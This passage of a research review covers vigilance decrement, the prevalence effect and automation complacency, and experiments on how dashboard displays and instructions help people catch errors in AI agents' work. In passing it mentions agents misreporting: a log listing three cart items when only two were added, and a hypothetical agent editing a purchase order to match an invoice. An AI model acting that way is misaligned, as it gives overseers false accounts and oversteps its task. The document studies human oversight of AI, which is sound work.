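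None of this explains why people lapse. According to the most popular theory, monitoring uses up a limited mental resource, but *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls that theory at best qualitative and vague. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause as a central open question.

The best remedy for an employer depends on why performance declines. Breaks should help with lapses, and feedback might correct a criterion that has become too strict. If reviewers lose track of the standard, showing the payment rules next to the trace might be enough. More training in recognising faults would make sense if reviewers were poor at it from the start, but it probably wouldn't prevent these declines.

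Early evidence also hints that monitoring practice can build skill. At a 1961 symposium on vigilance, a participant reported that people made more correct detections and fewer false ones from one day to the next. Broadbent pointed out that a change of criterion could not produce both changes, so their sensitivity must have improved. This was a remark in a discussion, not a controlled retention test, but the gain it described lasted beyond a single session.

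### When faults are rare

Mackworth's targets were rare as well as spread over a long watch, and rarity alone causes misses. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had observers search for a tool in cluttered images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, a laboratory version of baggage screening. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose about fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

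People may miss rare targets because they give up the search sooner or want more evidence before reporting one. Sometimes they get used to pressing the "nothing there" button and press it too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of displays. They give more weight to inattention than to these other explanations.

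Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested expert readers of breast scans on the same cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancers are rare, and 12% when cancers were common. They evidently had the skill to recognise many of the cancers they missed in clinical work.

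A skill test can therefore overstate how well a reviewer will do at work. If half the runs in an unaided test are faulty, the reviewer may catch a far larger share of them than in a real queue where 2% are faulty. Comparing this year's score with last year's is also misleading unless the share of faulty runs was the same in both tests.

Flags also change the prevalence of faults. In the earlier example, about 27% of the flagged runs were faulty, compared with 0.2% of the unflagged ones. The prevalence effect suggests that reviewers will miss a larger share of the faults in the unflagged runs, even if they open every trace.

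Particular kinds of fault can be rare even when faults in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. Thirty of these were in less than 0.15% of the luggage, and players spotted them in only 27% of the cases when they appeared, compared with 92% for items that were in more than 1% of the luggage. Players had also had less practice with the ultra-rare items, so the gap probably reflects both the prevalence effect and unfamiliarity. Both also make it harder for a reviewer to spot a new kind of agent error.

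The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also led to more false alarms.

### Do artificial tasks exaggerate the decline?

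A reviewer might reasonably doubt that watching a pointer has much to do with the job. Mackworth's participants had one chance to catch each brief event, at a pace set by the machine, whereas a reviewer of finished work can scroll back. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws a similar contrast between vigilance experiments, where the signal disappears, and medical screening, where the image stays up until the expert moves on. Klein and Feltmate accept that researchers have often given up realism for experimental control.

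An experiment that looks more like work at a dashboard gives the objection some support. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley told online participants to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, each showing the activity on one server. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, with a standard deviation of 20 in both cases, so participants could learn little from one number and had to judge the average of the four. Malicious activity made up 20% of the displays. After a short practice with feedback, participants worked for 12 minutes without it. The researchers analysed the results of 180 people.

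Detection hardly changed. Between the first and last four minutes, hits fell by about one percentage point, and so did false alarms. The model behind the analysis explains how this could happen even though participants lapsed more:

P(report) = (1 − lapse rate) × Φ((average − cutoff) / noise) + lapse rate × guess rate

Φ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point, and "noise" is the error in a participant's mental estimate of the average. The lapse rate rose from about 5% to 7%, and when participants lapsed, they became less likely to guess "malicious". But the noise fell from 8.7 to 8.0, which means participants had become slightly better at averaging the numbers. With these average parameter estimates, the formula gives a hit rate of about 80% in both blocks. If only the lapses and guesses had changed, the hit rate would have dropped by about one percentage point.

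So participants appear to have improved at the judgement itself while paying slightly less attention. They improved without feedback, though the practice session may still have been having an effect. Twelve minutes is also far shorter than a shift, and 20% is a high prevalence for serious faults.

Other tasks with symbols have given mixed results. In 1984 Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits and asked them to find pairs that fitted a rule. Detection fell over time with a simple rule but rose with a more complicated one. Later experiments with complicated rules did not reproduce the rise. Harder reviewing might keep people more engaged, but the results are too mixed to rely on.

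The main reason not to dismiss the laboratory findings is evidence from professionals. Besides the breast-screening result, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the prevalence effect in airport screeners and in drivers watching for hazards. In 2014, Sawyer and colleagues reported a vigilance decrement in cyber intrusion detection. Laboratory tasks may also be too easy in some respects. Doctors who screen for breast cancer in North America find three or four cases per thousand women, while targets in most experiments are much more common.

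The prevalence effect seems likely to apply to people who review AI traces, since it occurs with experts and with images that stay in view. The steep drop after the first half hour is less certain to apply to them. It is more relevant to live monitoring, where a reviewer can miss a payment by looking away at the wrong moment. None of the experiments discussed here used an AI system's errors as targets, so both conclusions are drawn by analogy.

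### Monitoring automation that sometimes fails

A dashboard reviewer also knows that software is already checking for faults. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, recreated this situation in a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, forty people steered by hand and managed fuel while automation checked for system malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share the automation caught stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

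After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The constant group included participants with consistently poor automation, who had good reason to check it. The theory of rational checking, which predicts that people check more when errors are common, does not easily explain this result. It fits better with the idea that people stop paying attention to anything that behaves predictably.

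When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. That supports Parasuraman and Manzey's view that complacency arises when tasks compete for attention. A full-time reviewer with one queue may therefore be less prone to it than a programmer who approves an agent's actions while writing code. But other duties, such as answering messages or meeting a target for cleared runs, could easily create the same competition.

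Reviewers who occasionally see a dashboard's flags fail might keep checking for themselves. Nobody would deliberately make a dashboard unreliable for this reason, but researchers have tried safer ways of getting the same effect.

### Taking back control and practising with failures

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a version of this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). Participants again flew a simulator for three 30-minute sessions, while automation handled the engine readings. Halfway through, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Another group did so only if they had been monitoring poorly. For the comparison groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

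All the groups detected few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. After the spell of manual control, both groups that might take over detected significantly more failures than before. The researchers followed this benefit for about 40 more minutes of automated running. They didn't bring participants back weeks later, and participants looked for the same sort of engine problem throughout, so the experiment tested neither retention nor transfer as defined earlier.

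It is also unclear why the manual spell helped. People may have relearned what normal readings look like, remembered that the automation could fail, or just benefited from a change of activity, as Mackworth's participants did from a break. A comparison group that spent those ten minutes on an unrelated task would have helped distinguish these explanations. The study also measured monitoring with the automation switched on, so better scores could reflect more attention without any gain in unaided skill.

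A dashboard could do the equivalent by hiding its flags for ten minutes in each shift, so that reviewers judge traces without them. This would be easy to try. The 1996 result gives some reason to expect that reviewers would check better for the rest of that shift, but it is little evidence about the following month.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied training instead in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. The aid failed for some of them during training. The researchers measured complacency directly by checking how much of the information needed to verify each recommendation participants looked up. They also had the aid give wrong advice to see who would follow it.

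Participants who had met failures in training checked significantly more, though they still didn't check everything they should have. Those who followed the wrong advice tended to be those who checked least, but people could check too little and still avoid the error. The benefit of training carried over into a later task, so this experiment is more relevant to lasting skill than a watch that ends after an hour. But it didn't test people after weeks or months, and the later task used the same simulated plant and aid. It also doesn't show whether participants would have been as careful with an unfamiliar aid, or one that failed by staying silent.

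A company could copy this by putting some wrong flags in its training material and leaving out some correct ones. Reviewers would probably learn to distrust the dashboard a little, which is useful, but they might open many more unflagged traces and still fail to recognise an edited purchase order when they read one.

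## Experiments on how displays and instructions affect error detection

Whether a reviewer notices an edited purchase order may depend on how the dashboard presents it. In several recent experiments, people judged the work of real AI agents, which is much closer to a reviewer's job than watching a clock or flying a simulator. These experiments show which displays and instructions help people catch errors, but they mostly measured performance in a single sitting, while people still had the aid. A display could improve that performance without teaching its users anything.

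### Reading the whole trace

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with twelve people each, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and runs code. Its standard display is close to a full trace, showing the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

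In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred in six runs, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

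Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many focused on the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer looked odd. This works for conspicuous errors but can miss an estimated price, because it looks like any other price.

Reading the log more carefully would not always have helped either. When one participant was ordering food, the log listed three items added to the cart, but the browser showed only two. The participant read the log and believed it, and could have caught the mistake only by comparing the log with the browser.

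Some people noticed a problem but failed to fix it, so these counts aren't miss rates. The study also tested only one display, so it shows that people struggle with full traces but not that another display would be better.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

For their next study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays:

- The flowchart had a box for each main action and arrows for their order.
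- The citation display was a short written justification of the answer. Clicking an underlined phrase opened a screenshot that supported it.
- The specification display was a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, with a list of assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium, one assumption was that the family wanted no guest passes.

The researchers wrote all of these by hand, so the results show what such displays might achieve if software could produce them equally well. They also relied on the agent's own account, ticking a requirement on the checklist if the trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't.

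Twelve people, eight of whom had been in the earlier study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could also reply that there wasn't enough information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

| Display | Correct judgements on wrong answers | Correct judgements on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
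| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers work out at 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23, so only three judgements separate each display from the next in the ranking. Each display had its own set of tasks, and the specification's tasks may have been easier. People also spent about a third longer on the specification, which could explain some of its advantage.

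Participants who accepted wrong answers most often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows a sensible plan but not how well the agent carried it out. Developers reason in much the same way when they assume a coding agent did what its plan described. Other participants trusted answers because they came with supporting evidence, although some hadn't looked at every screenshot.

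Participants also ranked the displays. On average they liked the full trace least, but those who ranked the displays by how well each one supported checking put it first. They seem to have known that the detail mattered but disliked reading it.

For the invoice run, a specification display might have listed "assumed the purchase order was out of date and changed it to match the invoice", which would have been far more useful than "1 discrepancy resolved". But the program that writes the list would have to classify the edit as an assumption, and a program that could do that could probably have flagged the run.

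### A checklist linked to the trace

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took people to the relevant step and highlighted the evidence in the screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

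The researchers reported their results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = (average with new display − average with old display) / standard deviation × correction for small samples

For example, when people correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives about −0.67, and the correction brings this to −0.65. The minus sign means that people took less time with the new display. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

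| Outcome | Old display | New display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all tasks | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all tasks | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | about −1.5 to 0.1 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, all tasks | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

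Loosely, a 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Only the interval in the bottom row excludes zero, and it barely does. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the new display could have either helped or harmed accuracy.

The claim that people found errors faster is also less certain than it seems, because it compares how long people took to find the errors they caught with each display, and these may have been different errors. Each person made several judgements, but the subgroup calculation treats these as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than calculated. Across all tasks, people saved 12 seconds, or about 5%.

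The published averages imply that participants in this sample caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display didn't improve the hit rate. Accuracy rose from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48 only because participants rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one.

The change in confidence may be the most worrying result. With the old display, people who accepted an answer gave an average confidence of 5.0 if it was right and 3.6 if it was wrong, so an employer could have sent the low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so confidence no longer distinguished good approvals from bad ones. The averages for wrong answers come from only eleven missed errors per display, so the result needs a larger study. If it holds up, losing this signal is a serious drawback for a display that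 saves only a few seconds.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks raised confidence, since they were prominent and sometimes false. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

Accuracy may also have been similar because many participants did the task themselves in the browser. A reviewer who can redo the work depends less on how the dashboard presents it, which is a reason to care about unaided skill even when the display is good, although nobody could redo a thousand invoice runs.

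### Drawing a run as a graph

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, got a much larger improvement from a different display. Their tool, Trace2Flow, shows a finished run as a graph with a box for each step. Reviewers can open a box to see the step's input and output, and can rerun the step. Twenty regular users of AI agents each reviewed two or three runs, some with the graph and some with only a chat interface. Their judgments of whether the agent had completed the task were correct in 15 of 23 reviews with the graph (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%).

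People with the graph also recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% for people without it. They rated their own understanding at 4.5 out of 5, while people without the graph rated theirs at 3.9. In this case the people with the graph did understand more, since they also answered more questions about the process correctly. Wu and colleagues didn't time the reviews or ask how confident people were in each verdict.

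The two research groups' results probably differ in large part because their comparison displays differed. Everyone in the Magentic-UI experiment had the full trace with screenshots, while the chat interface in the Trace2Flow experiment showed the request, a progress checklist and the final output. The graph may have helped mainly because it showed the steps at all, and a plain trace might have helped nearly as much.

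How much the graph helped also varied with the type of error:

| What went wrong | Correct judgements with chat | Correct judgements with graph |
|---|---|---|
| The request swapped the destinations of two groups of news articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out a sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
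| The agent read the old customer reviews but didn't use them to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The swapped destinations and the missing sheet were visible in the shape of the graph. One participant looked at two branches and said, "There should be a third branch." The CV error was not visible in the graph, because a screening step looks the same whether or not the agent gets the geography right. The duplicate error showed up as a missing connection between two steps, but most people overlooked it.

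This may also explain why the flowchart did so badly in the earlier study. A diagram can show that a step is missing or in the wrong place, but not that the agent carried out a sensible step badly. In the invoice run, changing the purchase order would have appeared as an extra step between reading the invoice and paying it, so a diagram would probably have helped. It would have been little use if the agent had misread the amount.

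Accuracy also varied with how people used the display. Wu and colleagues watched recordings of the reviews and found that people who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 cases. Those who looked at both the output and the graph, but didn't compare them, were right in 4 of 8. People who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the request, were right in 17 of 23. Participants weren't assigned to these methods, so those who compared sources may just have been more careful. Still, a reviewer could use the habit of comparing sources on another dashboard, so it is a better candidate for lasting skill than knowing how to read a particular graph.

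The study included no error-free runs, which is a serious gap because someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. If a screen full of boxes merely made people more suspicious, their scores would have risen without any gain in sensitivity (d′), and the experiment could not have distinguished this from a real improvement.

### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

People who watch an agent work may see less of the situation than people who do the task themselves. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both arrangements in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 mock websites, each containing one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the work.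 They could pause the recording, or skip it if they disagreed with the agent.

People avoided more of the tricks when overseeing the agent. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for the pre-ticked box and from 45% to 82% for a confusingly worded question. The paper's text reports improvement on 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows ten improvements, four ties at 100% and two declines.

The agent may account for much of this result. When the researchers tested Operator without human oversight, it avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Those five are a better test of the people. Participants avoided them between 20% and 45% of the time when working alone and between 25% and 82% of the time when overseeing Operator, improving on four of the five. But Operator's pauses showed them where to look, much as a flag would.

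Tang and colleagues also noticed that overseers often ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This let them avoid a trick without recognising it. Because every site contained a trick, stopping never counted as a mistake, so this experiment provides no false-alarm rate either.

People noticed slightly less manipulation when overseeing the agent, reporting none in 66% of those tasks compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices, and eight described switching between its written plan and its actions. The recordings set the pace, so the experiment can't show whether oversight saves time.

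A gap of seven percentage points in self-reports from 22 people is weak evidence. If the gap is real, it matters for learning, because people can learn about faults from an aid only if they see the faults, and these overseers got better results while apparently seeing fewer of them.

### Aggregated data and confident predictions

A dashboard has to leave out most of the trace, and designers have to decide how much. In *The abstraction dial*, Lindberg argues that the answer should be flexible. When an agent produces hundreds of pages or thousands of lines of code, he says, checking takes so much effort that it becomes rational to go along with the output or ignore it completely. His proposed "abstraction dial" is meant to help people manage that load. People who tried the three shorter Magentic-UI displays asked for something similar, an overview they could open up for detail. The final display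 offered one, but the new group that tested it caught no more errors with it than with the standard display, so the idea sounds sensible but has little evidence so far.

Before agents were common, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues studied the same problem in hiring. In *Check the box!* (2023), people selected job applicants using a dashboard with AI recommendations. Those shown highly aggregated data spent less time on the data screen than those shown less aggregated data. People who checked the recommendations more thoroughly also chose more suitable applicants. Kupfer and colleagues recommend less aggregation, which is reasonable. But spending less time on a summary is only indirect evidence of a worse decision, and careful people may both check more and choose better.

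Displays can also show how sure the AI system is. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Yet overall they gave the predictions too little weight, partly because they overestimated how good their own information was.

Spending less effort on high-confidence predictions makes sense if the confidence scores are accurate. The drawback for skill is less obvious: reviewers would get less practice checking those predictions, including the ones that are wrong.

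### Instructions to look for evidence

Changing what reviewers have to do may work better than changing what they see. The best example comes from the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that universities use in admissions. Software alerts human proctors to possible "copy-typing", in which test takers transcribe a text instead of composing one, and the proctors review the alerts with a video of the session. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes how the company tested its proctors. Researchers attached fabricated alerts to particular moments in past sessions with no cheating, then gave the sessions to proctors as ordinary work.

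The proctors regularly scored above 90% on the company's accuracy checks, but they upheld half of the fabricated alerts. These alerts were arguably easier to dismiss than real false alarms. The software had found nothing suspicious in those sessions, so there was presumably no strange typing to mislead the proctors.

The company then changed its guidelines to describe alerts as preliminary, give proctors the final decision, and require independent evidence from the video before they upheld an alert. The software and its display stayed the same. Proctors rejected 71% of fabricated alerts under the new guidelines, up from 50%, but they also rejected 13% of genuine alerts, up from 9%.

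To see whether the proctors' judgement had improved or they had merely become more sceptical, count an upheld genuine alert as a hit and an upheld fabricated one as a false alarm:

| Guidelines | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 50% | 1.34 − 0 = about 1.3 | about −0.7 |
| Revised | 87% | 29% | 1.13 − (−0.55) = about 1.7 | about −0.3 |

The proctors became better at telling genuine alerts from fabricated ones (d′ rose), and they also wanted more evidence before upholding any alert (c moved up towards zero). If they had only become more sceptical, with d′ staying at 1.34, cutting false alarms to 29% would have lowered their hit rate to about 79%, but it stayed at 87%.

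The new guidelines prevent 21 mistakes for every 100 false alerts and add 4 for every 100 genuine ones, so they reduce the total number of mistakes if more than 16% of alerts are false. If wrongly accusing someone is worse than missing a cheat, as it probably is when a university place depends on the result, the share of false alerts needed to justify the guidelines is lower.

The company compared two consecutive studies and didn't randomly assign proctors to the old or new guidelines, so something else may have changed in between. The d′ values cover only sessions with an alert, so they don't measure whether a proctor could spot copy-typing that the software had missed. Looking for evidence presumably also takes longer, but Lee thinks deliberate slowing is desirable when the stakes are this high.

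The wording of the instructions may explain why this result appears to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions don't prevent automation bias. The Duolingo guidelines specified something people had to find, whereas people who are only warned to be careful have to work out what that involves.

Kupfer and colleagues also compared instructions. People who were told that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly and felt better about their decisions. Reminding people that they were responsible for the decision had neither effect. Explaining to dashboard reviewers how the flags go wrong therefore looks more promising than reminding them that they are accountable.

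An evidence rule could plausibly build skill, because it makes proctors practise the judgement each time they want to uphold an alert. But the effect could also wear off. After a few hundred alerts, proctors might stop looking for independent evidence and just glance at the video and write a familiar phrase in the notes.

### Committing to a judgement

Designers can go further and require people to think before they can accept an AI system's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an early test of such "cognitive forcing functions" in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and reported that the functions could reduce overreliance on AI. One version has people decide before they see the advice, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest adding cognitive forcing to displays like theirs, but haven't tested the combination.

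Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's advice at least gives people something to compare the advice with. The case for doing this depends on how strongly people follow advice once they have it. Lee cites a study from Wharton in which people could consult an AI assistant on reasoning questions. Compared with working alone, their accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time.

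Deciding first also produces an unaided judgement for every item, so an employer could track unaided skill over months without running a separate test. In the invoice example, the reviewer would judge the run from the trace, record a verdict and only then see whether the software had flagged it. But reading every trace without help takes up the time the dashboard was supposed to save, so a company would probably do this only for a sample.

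The questions reviewers answer also matter. Lee gives the example of software that detects headphones during an exam and asks a proctor whether to flag the session. If the object turns out to be a hearing aid, the proctor answers no, and the system records a detection error even though the software correctly picked out a headphone-like object. Lee proposes asking separately whether the detection was right and whether the candidate broke a rule. This is meant to produce better data for improving the software, but it could also give reviewers more useful feedback. A single yes-or-no answer can't show whether a proctor is good at seeing what happened but poor at applying the rules.

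### What repeated use might change

The experiments with agents don't show whether any of these effects would grow or fade with use. The Magentic-UI sessions lasted an hour, and the sessions on manipulative websites lasted roughly as long. In the Trace2Flow experiment, people reviewed two or three runs, and a run's position in the sequence had no significant effect on how often they were right. That result is very weak evidence about learning, because each person did so few reviews and the procedure included no feedback.

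After each review, Trace2Flow participants did a related task, such as screening the same candidates for a different job. People who had reviewed with the graph kept it and edited it for the new task, so their performance still depended on the aid and the task did not test transfer. They succeeded in 74% of these tasks, compared with 57% for people who wrote a new request instead, but Wu and colleagues found no significant difference.

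Several of the people who first tried Magentic-UI expected that, with more time and by giving the agent tasks it might fail at, they would learn what it could do and where to concentrate their checking. They may be right, since testing where an agent fails gives a kind of feedback that approving finished runs doesn't.

On the other hand, a participant in the final Magentic-UI study admitted they could "shut [their] brain off when using these systems". The same reviewer could learn where the agent usually fails and stop thinking about the rest. To find out, researchers would need to test reviewers unaided before and after several weeks of ordinary work with one display.

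## Experiments that take the aid away

The display experiments kept the aid on, so they did not measure what participants could do without it. Switching the aid off can measure this, but what the result shows depends on what it is compared with.

The difference between a reviewer's aided and unaided scores measures only how much the aid contributes. To find out whether the aid has changed the reviewer's own skill, researchers have to compare unaided scores with other unaided scores.

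The experiment closest to dashboard review compared aided with unaided marking. Experiments on essay writing, programming and mathematics compared unaided scores, but their tasks are less like dashboard review.

### Reviewing advertisements with the findings hidden

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anoki reviews AI-made advertisements. Its software turns a product's catalogue page into a 15-second video. The video models sometimes invent details, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers or a suitcase wheel in the wrong place. Other AI models, called judges, look for these errors and list their findings scene by scene. A reviewer must accept or reject every finding with a thumbs up or down, and can add problems the judges missed. A thumbs up copies the finding into the reviewer's own answer.

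Apart from the subject matter, this task closely resembles a dashboard reviewer's job. In both, software flags items and a person decides whether to reject them.

Five reviewers from the company reviewed 120 ads with the findings on screen. Two people, R1 and R2, then reviewed 60 of those ads (280 scenes) with the findings hidden. R1 had never seen the ads, while R2 had reviewed all 60 with the findings about two weeks earlier. The table gives the share of scenes in which reviewers marked the product as wrong.

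| Reviewers | Findings shown | Findings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the original reviewers, and average of R1 and R2 | 58% | 26% |
| R1 | – | 33% |
| R2, all 60 ads | 57% | 19% |
| R2, first 20 ads | 61% | 25% |
| R2, middle 20 ads | 50% | 21% |
| R2, last 20 ads | 59% | 12% |

The gap in the top row was 31 points before rounding, with a 95% interval of 24 to 39. That row compares different people, and it compares a majority vote with an average of individuals. R2's figures avoid both problems because the same person looked at the same scenes twice. If R2 remembered any of the earlier findings, that should also have helped on the later pass and made the gap smaller.

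Haste explains only part of the gap. The median review took 4.1 minutes with findings and 2.9 without. But even when unaided reviewers spent at least 4.1 minutes on an ad, they marked the product as wrong in just 35% of scenes, while the original majority did so in 65% of scenes from the same ads.

R2's unaided marking also fell by half over the session, while the median time per ad dropped from 4.4 to 1.5 minutes. This looks like the vigilance decrement seen in laboratory studies. It probably reflects lower attention or a stricter criterion for marking, since people don't lose a skill over sixty short videos. R2's aided marking held steady, perhaps because R2 had to respond to each finding on screen before submitting a review.

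The decline is weak evidence about reviewers in general. R1 also sped up, from 4.3 to 2.5 minutes per ad, but marked 31%, 37% and 30% of scenes in the three parts of the session. Agarwaal and colleagues added the session analysis after they had read the results. R2's falling marks have a p-value of 0.04, so chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about one time in 25.

### Dependence without a measure of accuracy

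Seeing the judge's findings clearly changed what reviewers marked. This doesn't show that they judged worse without the findings, because nobody had independently labelled these 280 scenes as faulty or sound. Some of the extra marks could be real errors that people overlook until someone points them out, and others could be false alarms copied from the judge.

The reviewers accepted 75% of the product judge's findings, but only 46% of its flags were right on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. The gap could reflect overreliance, but the share of flags that are right also depends on how many scenes are faulty, which may differ between the two sets.

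On the separate set, the judge flagged 26 of 29 faulty scenes (90%) and 30 of 91 sound ones (33%). In the main review it flagged 70% of scenes. If its hit rate and false-alarm rate were the same there, the prevalence of faulty scenes, p, satisfies

0.90p + 0.33(1 − p) = 0.70

This gives a prevalence of about 65%, and about 84% of the flags would have been right. In that case, reviewers who accepted 75% of the findings were, if anything, slightly too sceptical, and the unaided reviewers missed most of the errors.

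If instead 24% of scenes were faulty, as in the separate set, then at most about a third of the flags could have been right, and reviewers accepted many false ones. The unaided rate of 26% would be close to the true rate, although the reviewers might still have marked the wrong scenes. Agarwaal and colleagues think the main review probably contained more faulty scenes than the separate set, but they acknowledge they can't tell how much of the acceptance was misplaced trust.

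Reviewers used some judgement, at least on the items the software showed them. They rejected 153 of the pronunciation judge's 187 findings. They accepted 90% of the findings about garbled text on products, but only 61% of those about a wrong shape, colour, logo or marking.

The work R1 and R2 did alone gives less reason for confidence. They agreed only slightly better than chance about which products were wrong (a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so at least one of them was making many mistakes. R2's unaided marks matched R2's own earlier marks hardly any better, with a kappa of 0.22.

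A detail in the supplement bears more directly on whether people can learn from flags. The judge had flagged 68% of the 280 scenes, so about 68% of random marks would land on flagged scenes. The figure was 74% for R1, who was new to the ads, and 93% for R2. R2 marked about 26% of the flagged scenes and 4% of the unflagged ones without seeing any flags, while R1 marked 36% and 27%.

R2 might have learned from the findings what a product error looks like. But R2 had also seen the findings on these particular ads, and might have remembered some of them. Or R2 might have marked only glaring errors, which the judge catches too. New ads with independent labels would help separate these explanations.

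The gap between R1's 33% and R2's 19% could just be a difference between two people, since there was one person on each side and R2 had no unaided score from before the work began. It therefore doesn't show that working with the findings reduced R2's skill.

### Writing an essay after using AI

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept?*, made the comparison that the advertising study lacks. They randomly assigned 900 adults to write an essay in one of three ways, then, 15 to 20 minutes later, had everyone write a second essay without AI. The essays were about public policy, such as whether cities should ban private cars from their centres.

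The interface controlled how people used the AI:

- In the draft-first group, the AI panel stayed hidden until participants submitted a position and a short outline. They then had to compare the AI's points with their own, record at least one disagreement and decide who was right, and write the final text in their own words.
- In the adoption group, participants read an instruction to have the AI generate the essay and use its text with minimal changes.
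- The comparison group wrote without AI.

Judging by the logs, most people followed these instructions. The draft-first group used 32% of the AI's text without rewriting it, compared with 73% in the adoption group.

Two raters who didn't know which group a writer belonged to scored the reasoning in each essay from 1 to 7. On the unaided essay, people who had adopted AI text scored 0.38 points lower (95% interval 0.18 to 0.59) than people who had never used AI, a small effect of 0.28 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average adopter would rank at about the 39th percentile of the comparison group.

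The draft-first group scored 0.21 points higher than the comparison group, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.41. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Liu and colleagues corrected for testing three outcomes. Drafting first seems to have avoided the loss, but there is no good evidence that it was better than writing alone.

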